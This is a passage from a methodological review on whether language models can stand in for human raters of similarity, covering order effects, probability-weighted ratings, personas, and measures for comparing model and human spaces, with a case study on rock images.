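Swapping the two items in a pair can change a model's rating. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024), eight models rated 21 pairs of countries in both orders, under several wordings and settings. All eight showed some asymmetry, though mostly not significant. When a single prompt asked about both orders, only GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3 always rated both orders the same.

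Some tasks produce much larger order effects. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave ratings in scenarios about men and women in different professions. The effect of presentation order varied with the profession. After setting aside the other factors, this interaction accounted for 28.5% of the variance in Claude's ratings and 37.7% in GPT-4o's. In people's ratings, it accounted for 0.2% and was not statistically significant.

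An order effect that is the same for every pair would do little harm to a map, but one that varies from pair to pair would move the points. To average out such effects, researchers would have to ask about every pair of rocks in both orders, which would take 129,240 requests.

### One number or a weighted average

Before a language model writes a rating, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number). Researchers often keep only the most probable rating, but they can use the others as well by calculating a weighted average:

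r = Σ p(k) k

Here k is a possible rating and p(k) is its probability. For example, *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) gives the probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating of the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery": 0.768 for a 2, 0.195 for a 3 and 0.037 for a 1. The most probable rating is 2, and the weighted average is 2.158. Providers usually supply logarithms of the probabilities, so researchers have to convert them back to probabilities, discard tokens that aren't ratings, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

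*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, keeps information that the most likely rating alone does not. Suppose a model gives one pair of rocks a 3 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45, and another pair a 3 with probability 0.55 and a 2 with probability 0.45. The most likely rating is 3 for both pairs, but the averages are 3.45 and 2.55. When 64,620 pairs each get one of nine ratings, an average of 7,180 pairs share each rating, so the ratings give nonmetric MDS no information about how to order those pairs.

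The improvement can be small. In Dickson and colleagues' study, weighted averages raised GPT-4o's mean correlation with the panel's attribute ratings from 0.807 to 0.835 when the prompts had no example images. The prompts had already asked for ratings to two decimal places, but GPT-4o's answers still fell into separate clusters. Sanders and colleagues used weighted averages for GPT-4o but single whole numbers for the other vision-language models, because their software for running those models didn't provide the probabilities. Some of GPT-4o's advantage over the others may therefore come from its finer ratings.

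Single answers can also differ from the weighted average for technical reasons. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), the correlation between the two ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model may need several tokens to write a number, and the most probable first token doesn't always begin the most probable number. Ratings from 1 to 9 avoid this problem because each is a single digit.

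If the probabilities aren't available, researchers can ask the same question repeatedly at a temperature above 0 and average the answers. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model should always choose the most probable token, although *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that commercial models can still vary slightly. At 1, the average of the answers estimates the same quantity as the weighted average. The scoring method in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) uses about 100 answers per question, which for the rocks would mean almost 6.5 million requests.

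### Why many samples are not many raters

A hundred answers from one model may look like the ratings of a hundred people, but averaging them does something different. One person's rating of a pair has three parts:

rating = average over all people + personal difference + noise

One person's rating of a pair differs from the average over all people by a personal difference, which would recur if they rated the pair again, and by noise, which changes from one occasion to the next. Both tend to cancel out as more people join the panel, so the panel's average approaches the average over all people. A model's answers vary around the model's own average, so collecting more of them measures that average more precisely but can't bring it closer to the human one.

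Suppose people's ratings of a pair have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the average of 30 people has a standard error of 0.27. A model's ratings of the same pair have a standard deviation of 0.3, but their average is 0.8 too high. Averaging 100 samples gives the model a standard error of only 0.03, which makes it look about nine times as precise as the panel but doesn't reduce the 0.8 error.

Repeated samples from a model often hardly vary. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only" in it. They also gave the 60 sentences to the language model Llama 3.3 70B, with the rating scale laid out in four ways. They ran each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 4,800 ratings. The model rated "only" sentences higher than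 "even" sentences, as people did, but it gave "only" sentences a 5 every time, while the human average was 4.31.

Raising the temperature to 2.0 changed little in a follow-up with some of the sentences. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer has a probability of 0.9999 and another 0.0001, the second still comes up only about 1% of the time at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature can spread responses across answers that are already likely, but it can't add a point of view that has almost no probability in the model.

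Many models newer than Llama 3.3 are also consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models complete their questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 employee profiles. The median reliability across repeats was 0.87, with a range of 0.52 to 0.93. A researcher who analyses such repeats as if they came from 20 people will get error bars that are much too small.

Using several models doesn't create a panel either. When Dickson and colleagues averaged the ratings of GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, the mean correlation with people was 0.82 without example images, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.81. With example images, it was 0.76, below GPT-4o's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all 37 of their models for each employee, and the result matched the human data less well than any single model did. Averaging removed differences between the simulated employees but kept the errors the models shared.

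### Do personas bring the differences back?

Researchers often try to restore the variety of a human panel by assigning the model personas. They describe a person in the prompt, for example by age, job and education, and ask the model to answer as that person would.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with the profiles of 100 real employees. Each profile had 11 fields, including gender, age, education, role and years in the job. The questionnaire had 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers to an item was 0.55 times that of the human answers for work performance and 0.47 times for engagement, although the prompts included an explicit instruction to use the full scale.

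The models' answers were also too consistent across the questionnaire's subscales, which should measure separate things, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. On average, 67% of subscale pairs in the models' answers were too closely related to count as separate by a standard test, compared with 33% in the employees' answers. The researchers suspect that a model reads a profile as describing, say, a hardworking person, and then answers every item accordingly. If this happened in direct ratings of rocks, a model that classed a rock as "rough" might also rate it as coarser, duller and less organized, and a map built from these ratings would have too few distinct axes.

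Even so, the profiles raised the models' average score on a combined measure of similarity to the human data by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a simple statistical program (0.82) that had learned only the distributions and correlations in the other 163 employees' answers. The 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines whether personas make models answer like the particular people they describe. It uses four public datasets that pair people's answers with a model's predictions. The median ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one was 0.49 in SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments. It was 0.58 and 0.63 in two sets of broader surveys and 0.99 in a political survey, where the comparison used only four questions.

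In all four datasets, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the model. On one set of 133 questions, the average scored 76.9 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 with detailed personas scored 75.8. The model's errors were larger on questions where people disagreed more, and they correlated with the average's errors at 0.709. This correlation is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, because almost any imperfect predictor does worse where people vary more.

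More detailed personas helped a little. With no description of the person, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variance in how people differed from the average answer. Demographic details raised this to 2.19%, and extensive records from earlier surveys raised it to 4.44%. Training the model on people's earlier answers increased the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the trained model was worse at predicting which people would differ from the average on which questions, so a realistic spread doesn't prove that a model has captured the differences between real people.

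These studies concern opinions and reported behavior, and people may differ less in how they see rocks. Murthy and colleagues studied similarity directly, using data that Louis Martí and colleagues had collected about animals and US politicians. Martí's group estimated the probability that people held more than one concept of each item, which averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Murthy and colleagues tried to reproduce this variety with small open models, using higher temperatures, personas, and unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt.

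Most of the models fell well short of the human figures, and they generally didn't show more variety for politicians than for animals. Their simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people did, but the disagreements rarely formed consistent groups, so the extra variety was mostly noise. The models had 7 billion parameters and are out of date, so the size of the shortfall may not apply to current ones. The method of looking for groups still applies, because it can distinguish consistent differences between raters from noise.

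### Noise and real differences

To separate noise from real differences, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions twice. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, about 2,000 people answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable differences between people made up 61.2% of the variance around the average answer, and noise made up the other 38.8%. A surrogate that reproduced all the stable differences and none of the noise would have a standard deviation about 0.78 (√0.612) times the human one. The ratio in that dataset was 0.58, so the model had lost real differences as well as noise.

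Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variance, 6.4 came from some people giving generally higher or lower answers than others. The other 54.8 came from differences between people that varied from question to question. The model recovered about a tenth of this second part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

A rater who rates every pair one point higher than other people do still puts the pairs in the same order, so nonmetric MDS would produce the same map. The map does change if a rater weights lightness and grain differently from other people, and INDSCAL needs such differences to determine the directions of the axes. If 20 sets of ratings all came from one model, their weights would differ only by noise.

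Averaging a human panel's ratings also hides these differences. For instance, a rater with red-green colour blindness may give little weight to hue, and the average won't show it. But researchers can still look for such differences in the individual raters' data, which they won't have if they collect only a model's ratings.

### When the mean is enough

Mean ratings are enough for a researcher who wants one map of how people, on average, see a set of items. They are also enough for using the map to predict average behavior, such as how often people as a group put a rock in each category, or for choosing pictures for a pilot study. For these uses, it doesn't matter if a model's answers vary little, provided that the averages are right.

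Across the ten attributes that Dickson and colleagues tested, GPT-4o's weighted averages correlated at 0.835 with the mean ratings of all 20 panel members. One person's ratings correlated at 0.76 on average with the mean of the other 19, so the model matched the panel's view better than a typical member did. But when the researchers split the panel into random halves, the average ratings of the two groups of ten correlated at 0.93, so GPT-4o could replace one rater for these attributes but not ten.

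The spread matters when a researcher decides how many people to recruit. Suppose two groups differ by half a point in their average rating, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 141 people per group. If the researcher takes the standard deviation from a model whose answers vary half as much, the calculation gives about 35 people per group. A study of that size would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė advise against using language models for such calculations and recommend statistical methods based on real answers.

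A researcher also needs the spread among raters to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement with human data that the data's own unreliability allows. A model's consistency with itself can't supply this estimate, and its repeated answers can't show whether a panel contains groups that see the items differently. Missing such groups is a bigger risk for some sets of items than for others. Izydorczyk and Bröder's raters, for instance, agreed much less about countries than about mammals.

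*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to establish validity separately for each way of generating answers and each use of them. For similarity ratings, researchers need a human panel to rate at least some of the pairs so they can check the averages. To check the differences between people, they also need the same people to rate some pairs twice.

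## What it means for two spaces to match

When a panel and a surrogate have rated the same items, common measures of how well their ratings agree can lead to opposite conclusions, because each measure is designed to ignore certain differences.

Suppose a panel's map of four rocks has coordinates of ±2 for lightness and ±1 for grain, while a surrogate's map of the same rocks has ±1 for lightness and ±2 for grain. Ann and Ben, the raters in the INDSCAL example, differed in this way, with the same axes but different weights.

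### Matrix correlation

The simplest measure is the correlation between the two tables of pairwise similarities or distances. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) traces it to the 1960s, when researchers studying epidemics wanted to know whether cases of diseases such as leukaemia that were close in time were also close in space. In 1967 Mantel correlated a table of time differences with a table of spatial distances. Neuroscientists later made the same calculation the core of representational similarity analysis.

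Matrix correlation is computed directly from the ratings, not from the MDS map, so a poor MDS solution can't affect it. It also doesn't change if one rater's scale has a different zero or unit. The rank-order version (Spearman's) is also unaffected by any distortion that leaves the pairs in the same order, such as GPT-4o's tendency to give low ratings.

The correlation between the two sets of distances does depend on how each map weights its dimensions. In the example, rocks that differ only in grain are 2 units apart on the panel's map and 4 on the surrogate's. Rocks that differ only in lightness are 4 units apart on the panel's map and 2 on the surrogate's, and rocks that differ in both are 4.47 units apart on both maps. The correlation across the six pairs is −0.16, so the maps appear to have nothing in common.

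Matrix correlation can also overstate the match when the items fall into clear groups. Suppose 20 items form two groups of ten. People rate pairs from different groups 4 points less similar on average than pairs from the same group, and ratings within each type of pair have a standard deviation of 1. A surrogate that reproduces the 4-point gap but is otherwise random, with the same spread, would correlate with people at about 0.80. Within either group, its expected correlation would be 0. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs within each group would reveal this.

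### Procrustes alignment

Matrix correlation compares two spaces without placing them in a shared space. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of measurement from bringing two systems into a shared space, which allows more specific comparisons. Procrustes alignment brings two maps into a shared space by shifting, turning, reflecting and rescaling one to fit the other as closely as possible.

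Let X be the table of human coordinates and Y the table of the surrogate's, with one row per item. The analyst first subtracts the mean of each column, so both maps are centred on zero, and then divides each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so both have a total size of 1. The remaining task is to find the rotation R (reflections are allowed) and the scale s that minimise the sum of squared differences:

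M² = min ‖X − sYR‖²

Multiplying this out gives 1 − 2st + s², where t is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates after the rotation. The best rotation therefore makes t as large as possible.

Singular value decomposition finds it in one calculation. It breaks the table YᵀX into a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation, written UΣVᵀ. The amounts of stretch are the singular values, σ. The best rotation is R = UVᵀ, which makes t equal to the sum of the singular values. The best scale is also s = t, so

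M² = 1 − (Σσ)² and R² = (Σσ)²

R² is the share of the variation in the human coordinates that the aligned map reproduces.

In the example, multiplying each rock's two lightness coordinates and adding the products gives 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, and grain also gives 8. The squared coordinates in each map add up to 20, so after both tables are resized, each singular value is 8/20, or 0.4. Their sum is 0.8, and R² is 0.64. The axes already line up, so rotation would not improve the fit. All of the remaining error arises because a single scale for the whole map can't widen lightness and narrow grain at the same time.

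Sanders and colleagues therefore allowed each axis its own scale when they aligned the rock maps. In the example, doubling the surrogate's lightness coordinates and halving its grain coordinates raises R² to 1. R² values from the two versions of Procrustes aren't comparable, so researchers should state which version they used.

Josse and Holmes describe a closely related measure, the RV coefficient, which compares the tables of scalar products from classical MDS. Like Procrustes R² with a single scale, it is unaffected by shifts, rotations and overall size, but it does change with weights. In the example, it is 0.47. Machine-learning researchers use a similar measure called centred kernel alignment.

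### Correlation axis by axis

After alignment, the analyst can correlate the two maps' coordinates separately for each axis. In the example, the surrogate's lightness coordinates are half the panel's and its grain coordinates are double, so both correlations are 1.0. The two maps have the same axes and differ only in the weights.

Two spaces have to be aligned before they are compared. *Measured or Real?* (2026) examines the internal features of an image network trained repeatedly from different random starting points. Individual features agreed across training runs at 0.003 before Procrustes alignment and 0.813 after. Someone who compared the raw features would have concluded that the runs had learned nothing in common.

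The other surrogate from the opening example gives lightness the right weight but has no grain axis, so its coordinates are ±2 and 0. The measures rank the two surrogates differently:

| Measure | Surrogate with weights reversed | Surrogate without a grain axis |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix correlation | −0.16 | 0.98 |
| RV coefficient | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes R², one overall scale | 0.64 | 0.80 |
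| Correlation on lightness | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correlation on grain | 1.0 | none |

The RV coefficient and Procrustes R², like matrix correlation, are higher for the surrogate without a grain axis. Grain accounts for only a fifth of the spread in the panel's map, so leaving it out lowers the scores only slightly.

Which surrogate is better depends on the use. Someone who fits new weights to human data, as the generalized context model allows, can correct the reversed weights but can't recover a missing axis. Someone who uses the distances directly, for example to find near-duplicate pictures, may be better off with no grain axis than with the wrong weights.

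Axis correlations don't fall when a surrogate has an extra axis that people don't use, even if that axis dominates its distances. They can also reach 1.0 on an axis where the surrogate's items hardly differ, so a high correlation doesn't show that the axis contributes much to the surrogate's distances.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, applied Procrustes alignment to survey answers. They gave GPT-5.4 the demographic profiles of 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore and collected 30 sets of simulated answers for each profile to 27 questions on immigration and morality. The simulated averages differed from the human averages by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation, which the researchers call moderately faithful.

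Lam and colleagues then made two-dimensional maps of the answer options, placing options close together if the same respondents tended to choose them. When the model answered all the questions in one prompt, the Procrustes R² between its map and the human one was 0.53 for immigration and 0.24 for morality. Corresponding axes correlated at 0.77 and 0.69 for immigration and at 0.48 and 0.60 for morality. (These are reported as Tucker's coefficient of congruence, which equals the ordinary correlation when the coordinates are centred.) Giving the model the questions in small batches did not improve the match overall.

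Averages can look acceptable while the relations between answers are badly wrong. Maps of these relations depend on differences between respondents, which the model mostly failed to reproduce. On 11 of the 19 moral questions, its answers collapsed to a single option. However, a map made from average similarity ratings doesn't need variety among raters, so this kind of failure would harm it less.

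### Matching items without labels

Matrix correlation and Procrustes alignment both use the fact that the first rock in one table is the first rock in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport removes this information. It receives two tables of distances with no labels and tries to work out which item is which from the pattern of distances alone. It minimises

GWD = min Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

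D_ij is the human distance between items i and j, D′_kl is the surrogate's distance between items k and l, and the sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. The table Γ records how much of each human item the method assigns to each of the surrogate's items, with every item receiving the same total. Assigning i to k and j to l adds little to the sum if the two distances are similar. The researchers then restore the labels and calculate the matching rate, which is the percentage of human items that the method assigned mainly to the same item in the surrogate's set.

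The method can fail completely on maps that share the same axes. In the example, both maps are 4 by 2 rectangles, but the long side represents lightness in the panel's map and grain in the surrogate's. Matching long side to long side gives a distance of 0, a perfect score, but puts either two of the four rocks in the right place or none. A rectangle is also too symmetrical for this test, because the method couldn't reliably match it even to an exact copy. Real sets of items are usually less symmetrical.

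Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used the method on 93 colours. In their human data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness rated pairs of colours from 0 to 7 by how different the two colours looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used in web design, and rated every pair five times. The researchers also calculated distances between the colours using two standard colour models. RGB describes a colour by its red, green and blue components, and LAB is designed to reflect how people see colour differences.

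| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match one colour in 93, or 1.08%. LAB's correlation with human judgments was almost as high as GPT-4's (0.71 compared with 0.77), but the method matched only 4 of LAB's colours, compared with 85 of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation than LAB but more matches. Both GPT models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison still shows that spaces with similar correlations can have very different structures.

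However, the matching rate exaggerates some differences because it counts a colour matched to its nearest neighbour as a complete failure. Many of GPT-3.5's errors were of this kind, but LAB's were not.

A rank correlation ignores any distortion of the distances that preserves their order, but Gromov-Wasserstein matching compares the distances themselves. Kawakita and colleagues only rescaled each table to run from 0 to 1, so some of LAB's mismatches may come from a nonlinear difference in scale. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing each value in one table with the value of the same rank in the other before matching. Repeating the colour comparison with this step would show how much of LAB's failure is due to its scale.

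Like nonmetric MDS, the search can stop at a local minimum, so researchers run it hundreds of times from random starting points and keep the result with the smallest distance. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, ran it 500 times for each of 27 image networks, comparing each network with human judgments of 1,854 objects. The similarity matrices of CLIP models, which are trained to link images with text, correlated with the human matrix at about 0.5. Most other trained networks had correlations of about 0.4, whether or not people had labelled their training images.

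The matching rates separated the networks much more clearly. The best CLIP result was 26.2%, while SimCLR, a network trained on unlabelled images, matched 0%. But for most networks trained with labels or text, the arrangement with the smallest distance matched hardly any objects, even though other arrangements among the 500 matched about 10%. A low matching rate can therefore result from a poor search as well as a poor model. Picking the arrangement with the most matches uses the labels and raises the matching rate expected by chance, so Takahashi and colleagues simulated the same selection with random arrangements to estimate that rate.

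Takahashi and colleagues also counted how often the method assigned an object to the right category, such as animals or tools. It did so about 50% of the time for three CLIP models, compared with about 15% by chance. For these models, the method often got the category right even when it missed the exact object.

A researcher who uses a surrogate's map knows which item is which, so a low matching rate doesn't by itself make the map unusable. The test is most useful for checking whether a high matrix correlation reflects fine detail or only broad groups.

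### How much agreement arises by chance

Rotating a map to fit another one will find some agreement even if the two are unrelated, just as regression finds a direction in a map for almost any attribute. For regression, the chance level follows a simple rule. If an axis has nothing to do with the target attribute, their squared correlation across n items still averages 1/(n − 1). When a map's p axes are uncorrelated with one another, their squared correlations add up, so the expected R² is

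p/(n − 1)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a general version for two unrelated spaces, with p axes in one and q in the other. The expected sum of the squared covariances between their axes is pq/(n − 1), provided that the axes have unit variance and are uncorrelated within each space. The square root of p/(n − 1) gives the approximate correlation that an analyst should expect from a random target:

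| Items | With 2 axes | With 8 axes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 93 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 360 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

With eight axes, a random target would produce a correlation of 0.76 for 15 items and a perfect fit for nine. With all 360 rock pictures, the chance level is only 0.15, well below GPT-4o's weakest axis correlation with people, which is 0.32 for hue.

These figures apply to regression, which uses a separate set of weights for each target axis, or 64 weights for eight axes. A rotation in eight dimensions has only 28 angles and must fit all the axes at once, so its chance correlations are somewhat lower. Giving each axis its own scale adds a little more freedom.

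The RV coefficient has the same problem. In simulations that Josse and Holmes describe, it rose only from 0.85 for unrelated sets of measurements to 0.99 for closely related ones. Matrix correlation is safer because it averages exactly 0 over all possible relabellings of the items, although a single relabelling can still produce a high value when there are few items.

One solution is to fit the rotation to some of the items and calculate the axis correlations on the others. Chance agreement in the first group doesn't carry over to the second, so an unrelated map should score about 0. *Measured or Real?* recommends held-out alignment. The method needs enough items for both groups, which is a problem for the small sets that most need the check.

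### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the chance level for any measure without a formula. The researcher randomly shuffles the item labels in one table, repeats the whole analysis, including any alignment, and records the score. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(K + 1)

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 500 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

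The researcher has to shuffle the items, not the individual cells of the table. Josse and Holmes point out that these are different tests. Every distance involving a particular rock depends on where that rock lies, so the pairs aren't independent, and shuffling cells treats them as if they were.

The surrogate without a grain axis has a matrix correlation of 0.98 with the panel, but it places the four rocks at just two points, two rocks at each. There are only three ways to divide four rocks into two pairs, so one in three relabellings gives the same correlation, and the p-value is 0.33. Shuffling the six distances separately would mistakenly give 1/15, or 0.07, because there are 15 ways to place the two zeros, and would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

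Trying many analyses and reporting the best one also raises the score expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues discuss this problem for neural networks, where researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. That score tends to rise with the number of layers, even if the networks are unrelated. The same problem arises when a researcher tries ten prompts, five models and several numbers of axes. The researcher must then repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset and compare the real maximum with the maximums from the shuffled data.

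Gröger and colleagues also turn the test into a corrected score. They set scores below the significance threshold to 0 and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement stays at 1. The correction changed the answer to a prominent question in machine learning, whether networks trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they get larger. Most of the apparent trend disappeared with measures of overall structure, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained significant.

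A significant result shows only that the two spaces are related to some degree. With 360 items, even a weak relationship is enough to reach significance, so a surrogate can pass the test easily and still be a poor replacement for a human panel.

### Noise ceilings

At the other end of the scale, noise in a panel's averages keeps even a perfect surrogate from correlating with them at 1.0. The noise ceiling depends on the panel's reliability:

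ceiling = √reliability

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because reliability compares two noisy panel averages, while a perfect surrogate has no noise. *SCRIBE* (2026) and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) both calculate it this way. For Izydorczyk and Bröder's food, country and mammal panels, the ceilings are 0.97, 0.93 and 0.98.

The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the agreement between random halves of a panel for the size of the whole panel. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

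kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe street scenes look with people's ratings. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.138, and the ceiling on the model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.737. The model's correlation of 0.262 was therefore 35% of what was possible. By the formula, the ceiling would have been 0.37 with one rating per image and about 0.91 with 30.

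The rock data have this problem too. Most pairs of pictures received only one or two ratings. Sanders and colleagues found that every model correlated only modestly with these ratings, and suggested noise in the human data as the likely reason. They therefore averaged the ratings for each of the 435 pairs of different rock types before comparing the models. Averaging gives a much higher ceiling, but it can't show whether a model correctly judges differences between two pieces of granite.

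Some studies use a different ceiling, the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both kinds because they measure different things. The single-rater ceiling is the score of a typical person, and the other is the score of a model whose ratings match the true average exactly.

For the rock attributes, GPT-4o scored 0.835, above a typical person's 0.76 but below the ceiling of 0.98. That ceiling comes from the agreement between halves of Dickson and colleagues' 20-person panel, which implies a reliability of about 0.96 for the full panel.

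*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) reports the correlation between two halves of the human data as its ceiling. This common choice can mislead because a model without noise can exceed that ceiling. If the halves correlate at 0.64, a perfect model would correlate with either half at 0.80.

Researchers who compare tables from individual participants sometimes calculate an upper ceiling by correlating each person's table with a group average that includes that person. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) points out that when the data are pure noise, this ceiling is still about 1/√n for n people. With 20 people, that is 0.22. Correlating each person's table with the average of the others removes this bias.

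The ceiling of an axis correlation or a Procrustes R² has no equally simple formula. Researchers can estimate it by resampling the human raters, building a new map from each sample, and aligning it with the original. Lam and colleagues did this with their survey data and got an R² of at least 0.9996, so sampling noise could explain almost none of the difference between the model's map and the human one. A small panel would give a much lower figure.

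### Correcting for unreliability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a way to estimate what a correlation would be without noise:

corrected r = observed r/√(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* applies this correction to image networks and brain recordings. The networks' tables had no measurement noise, so the correction used only the reliability of the brain data, 0.732. It raised one network's correlation from 0.390 to 0.456. For GPT-4o's attribute ratings of the rocks, the same correction raises the correlation only from 0.835 to about 0.85, so noise in the panel's averages explains very little of the model's shortfall.

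If the surrogate's ratings also vary between runs, dividing by both reliabilities estimates how well the surrogate would do if its ratings were averaged over unlimited runs. Researchers who will collect its ratings only once should correct for the panel's noise alone, because their data will include the surrogate's noise.

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero and that the errors in X and Y are unrelated. When these assumptions fail, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. *Measured or Real?* applies the correction to two scores that describe how a network learns individual training images. The corrected correlation was above 1 for 70 of the 100 image classes. Errors shared by both scores can raise the observed correlation, and the formula then inflates it further. The inflation is greater when reliability is low, because the formula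 divides by a smaller number.

The correction also can't remove consistent errors, such as a surrogate always overrating the similarity of shiny rocks. *Pixels over Symbols* reports the uncorrected correlations alongside the human reliability. Readers can then see how much higher the correlations could go given the noise, without relying on a corrected figure that may be too high.

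## Rock images: which visual axes the models recover

Rock pictures have provided the most detailed test so far of whether a model's axes match people's. For the same 360 pictures, researchers have similarity ratings and ratings of separate attributes, such as shininess, from both people and several models.

### The human benchmark

Nosofsky and colleagues chose rocks because geology students have to learn to tell them apart, and hoped to use theories of category learning to improve that teaching. They collected the pictures from the web and removed backgrounds and text labels. Ten of the 30 kinds of rock are igneous, ten are metamorphic and ten are sedimentary.

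Each student compared every kind of rock with every other kind, but the computer randomly picked which of the 12 pictures would represent each kind. The researchers excluded 21 students whose ratings hardly agreed with the average, which left about 1.8 ratings per pair of pictures. With random draws, about one in six pairs of pictures from different kinds would never have come up. Nonmetric MDS fitted such sparse data poorly, so the researchers used a metric version that assumes similarity falls linearly with distance.

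Six axes gave the best BIC, but the researchers kept eight because they could interpret the extra two. They rotated the map to match people's direct ratings of six attributes. The axes then correlated with those ratings at 0.95 for lightness, 0.85 for chromaticity (how colourful a rock is), 0.81 for shininess, 0.79 for grain size, 0.69 for organization and 0.65 for roughness. Organized rocks have regular bands, layers or an even grain, and disorganized ones look like fragments glued together. The axis names are only approximate, since the roughness axis, for instance, shares less than half its variance with people's ratings of roughness.

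The researchers identified the last two axes by looking at the pictures. One runs from green rocks to pink and red ones. The other seems to involve shape, with flat rocks toward one end and rounded or cube-like rocks toward the other. People later also rated red-green hue directly, so seven of the eight axes, all except shape, have attribute ratings.

### Asking about one attribute at a time

Dickson and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and three Claude 3 models to rate these seven attributes directly, along with three features that geologists use. Porphyritic texture means fragments embedded in a fine-grained background, conchoidal fracture means smooth, curved breaks like those in glass, and pegmatitic structure means very large crystals. GPT-4o's ratings correlated most strongly with the panel's average ratings on every attribute, tying with Claude 3 Sonnet's on lightness. The table shows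 GPT-4o's results without example images, next to two measures of how well people agreed with one another.

| Attribute | One person and the rest of the panel | Two halves of the panel | GPT-4o, single answer | GPT-4o, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Grain size | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Shininess | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chromaticity | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
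| Red-green hue | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Roughness | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Organization | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Porphyritic texture | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Conchoidal fracture | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pegmatitic structure | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's single answers agreed with the panel more closely than a typical person's did on seven of the ten attributes. Its weighted averages did so on all ten, though by only 0.01 for hue, roughness and organization.

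GPT-4o did not match the agreement between two halves of the panel on any attribute. It came closest on conchoidal fracture, where it scored 0.85 and the two halves scored 0.86, though the noise ceiling for that attribute is about 0.96.

The other models were much less consistent across attributes. Without example images, all five scored at least 0.79 on lightness. On grain size, Claude 3 Haiku scored −0.02 and Claude 3 Opus 0.25, while GPT-4o scored 0.89. These models are now old, but their results show that a good score on one easy attribute doesn't guarantee good scores on the rest.

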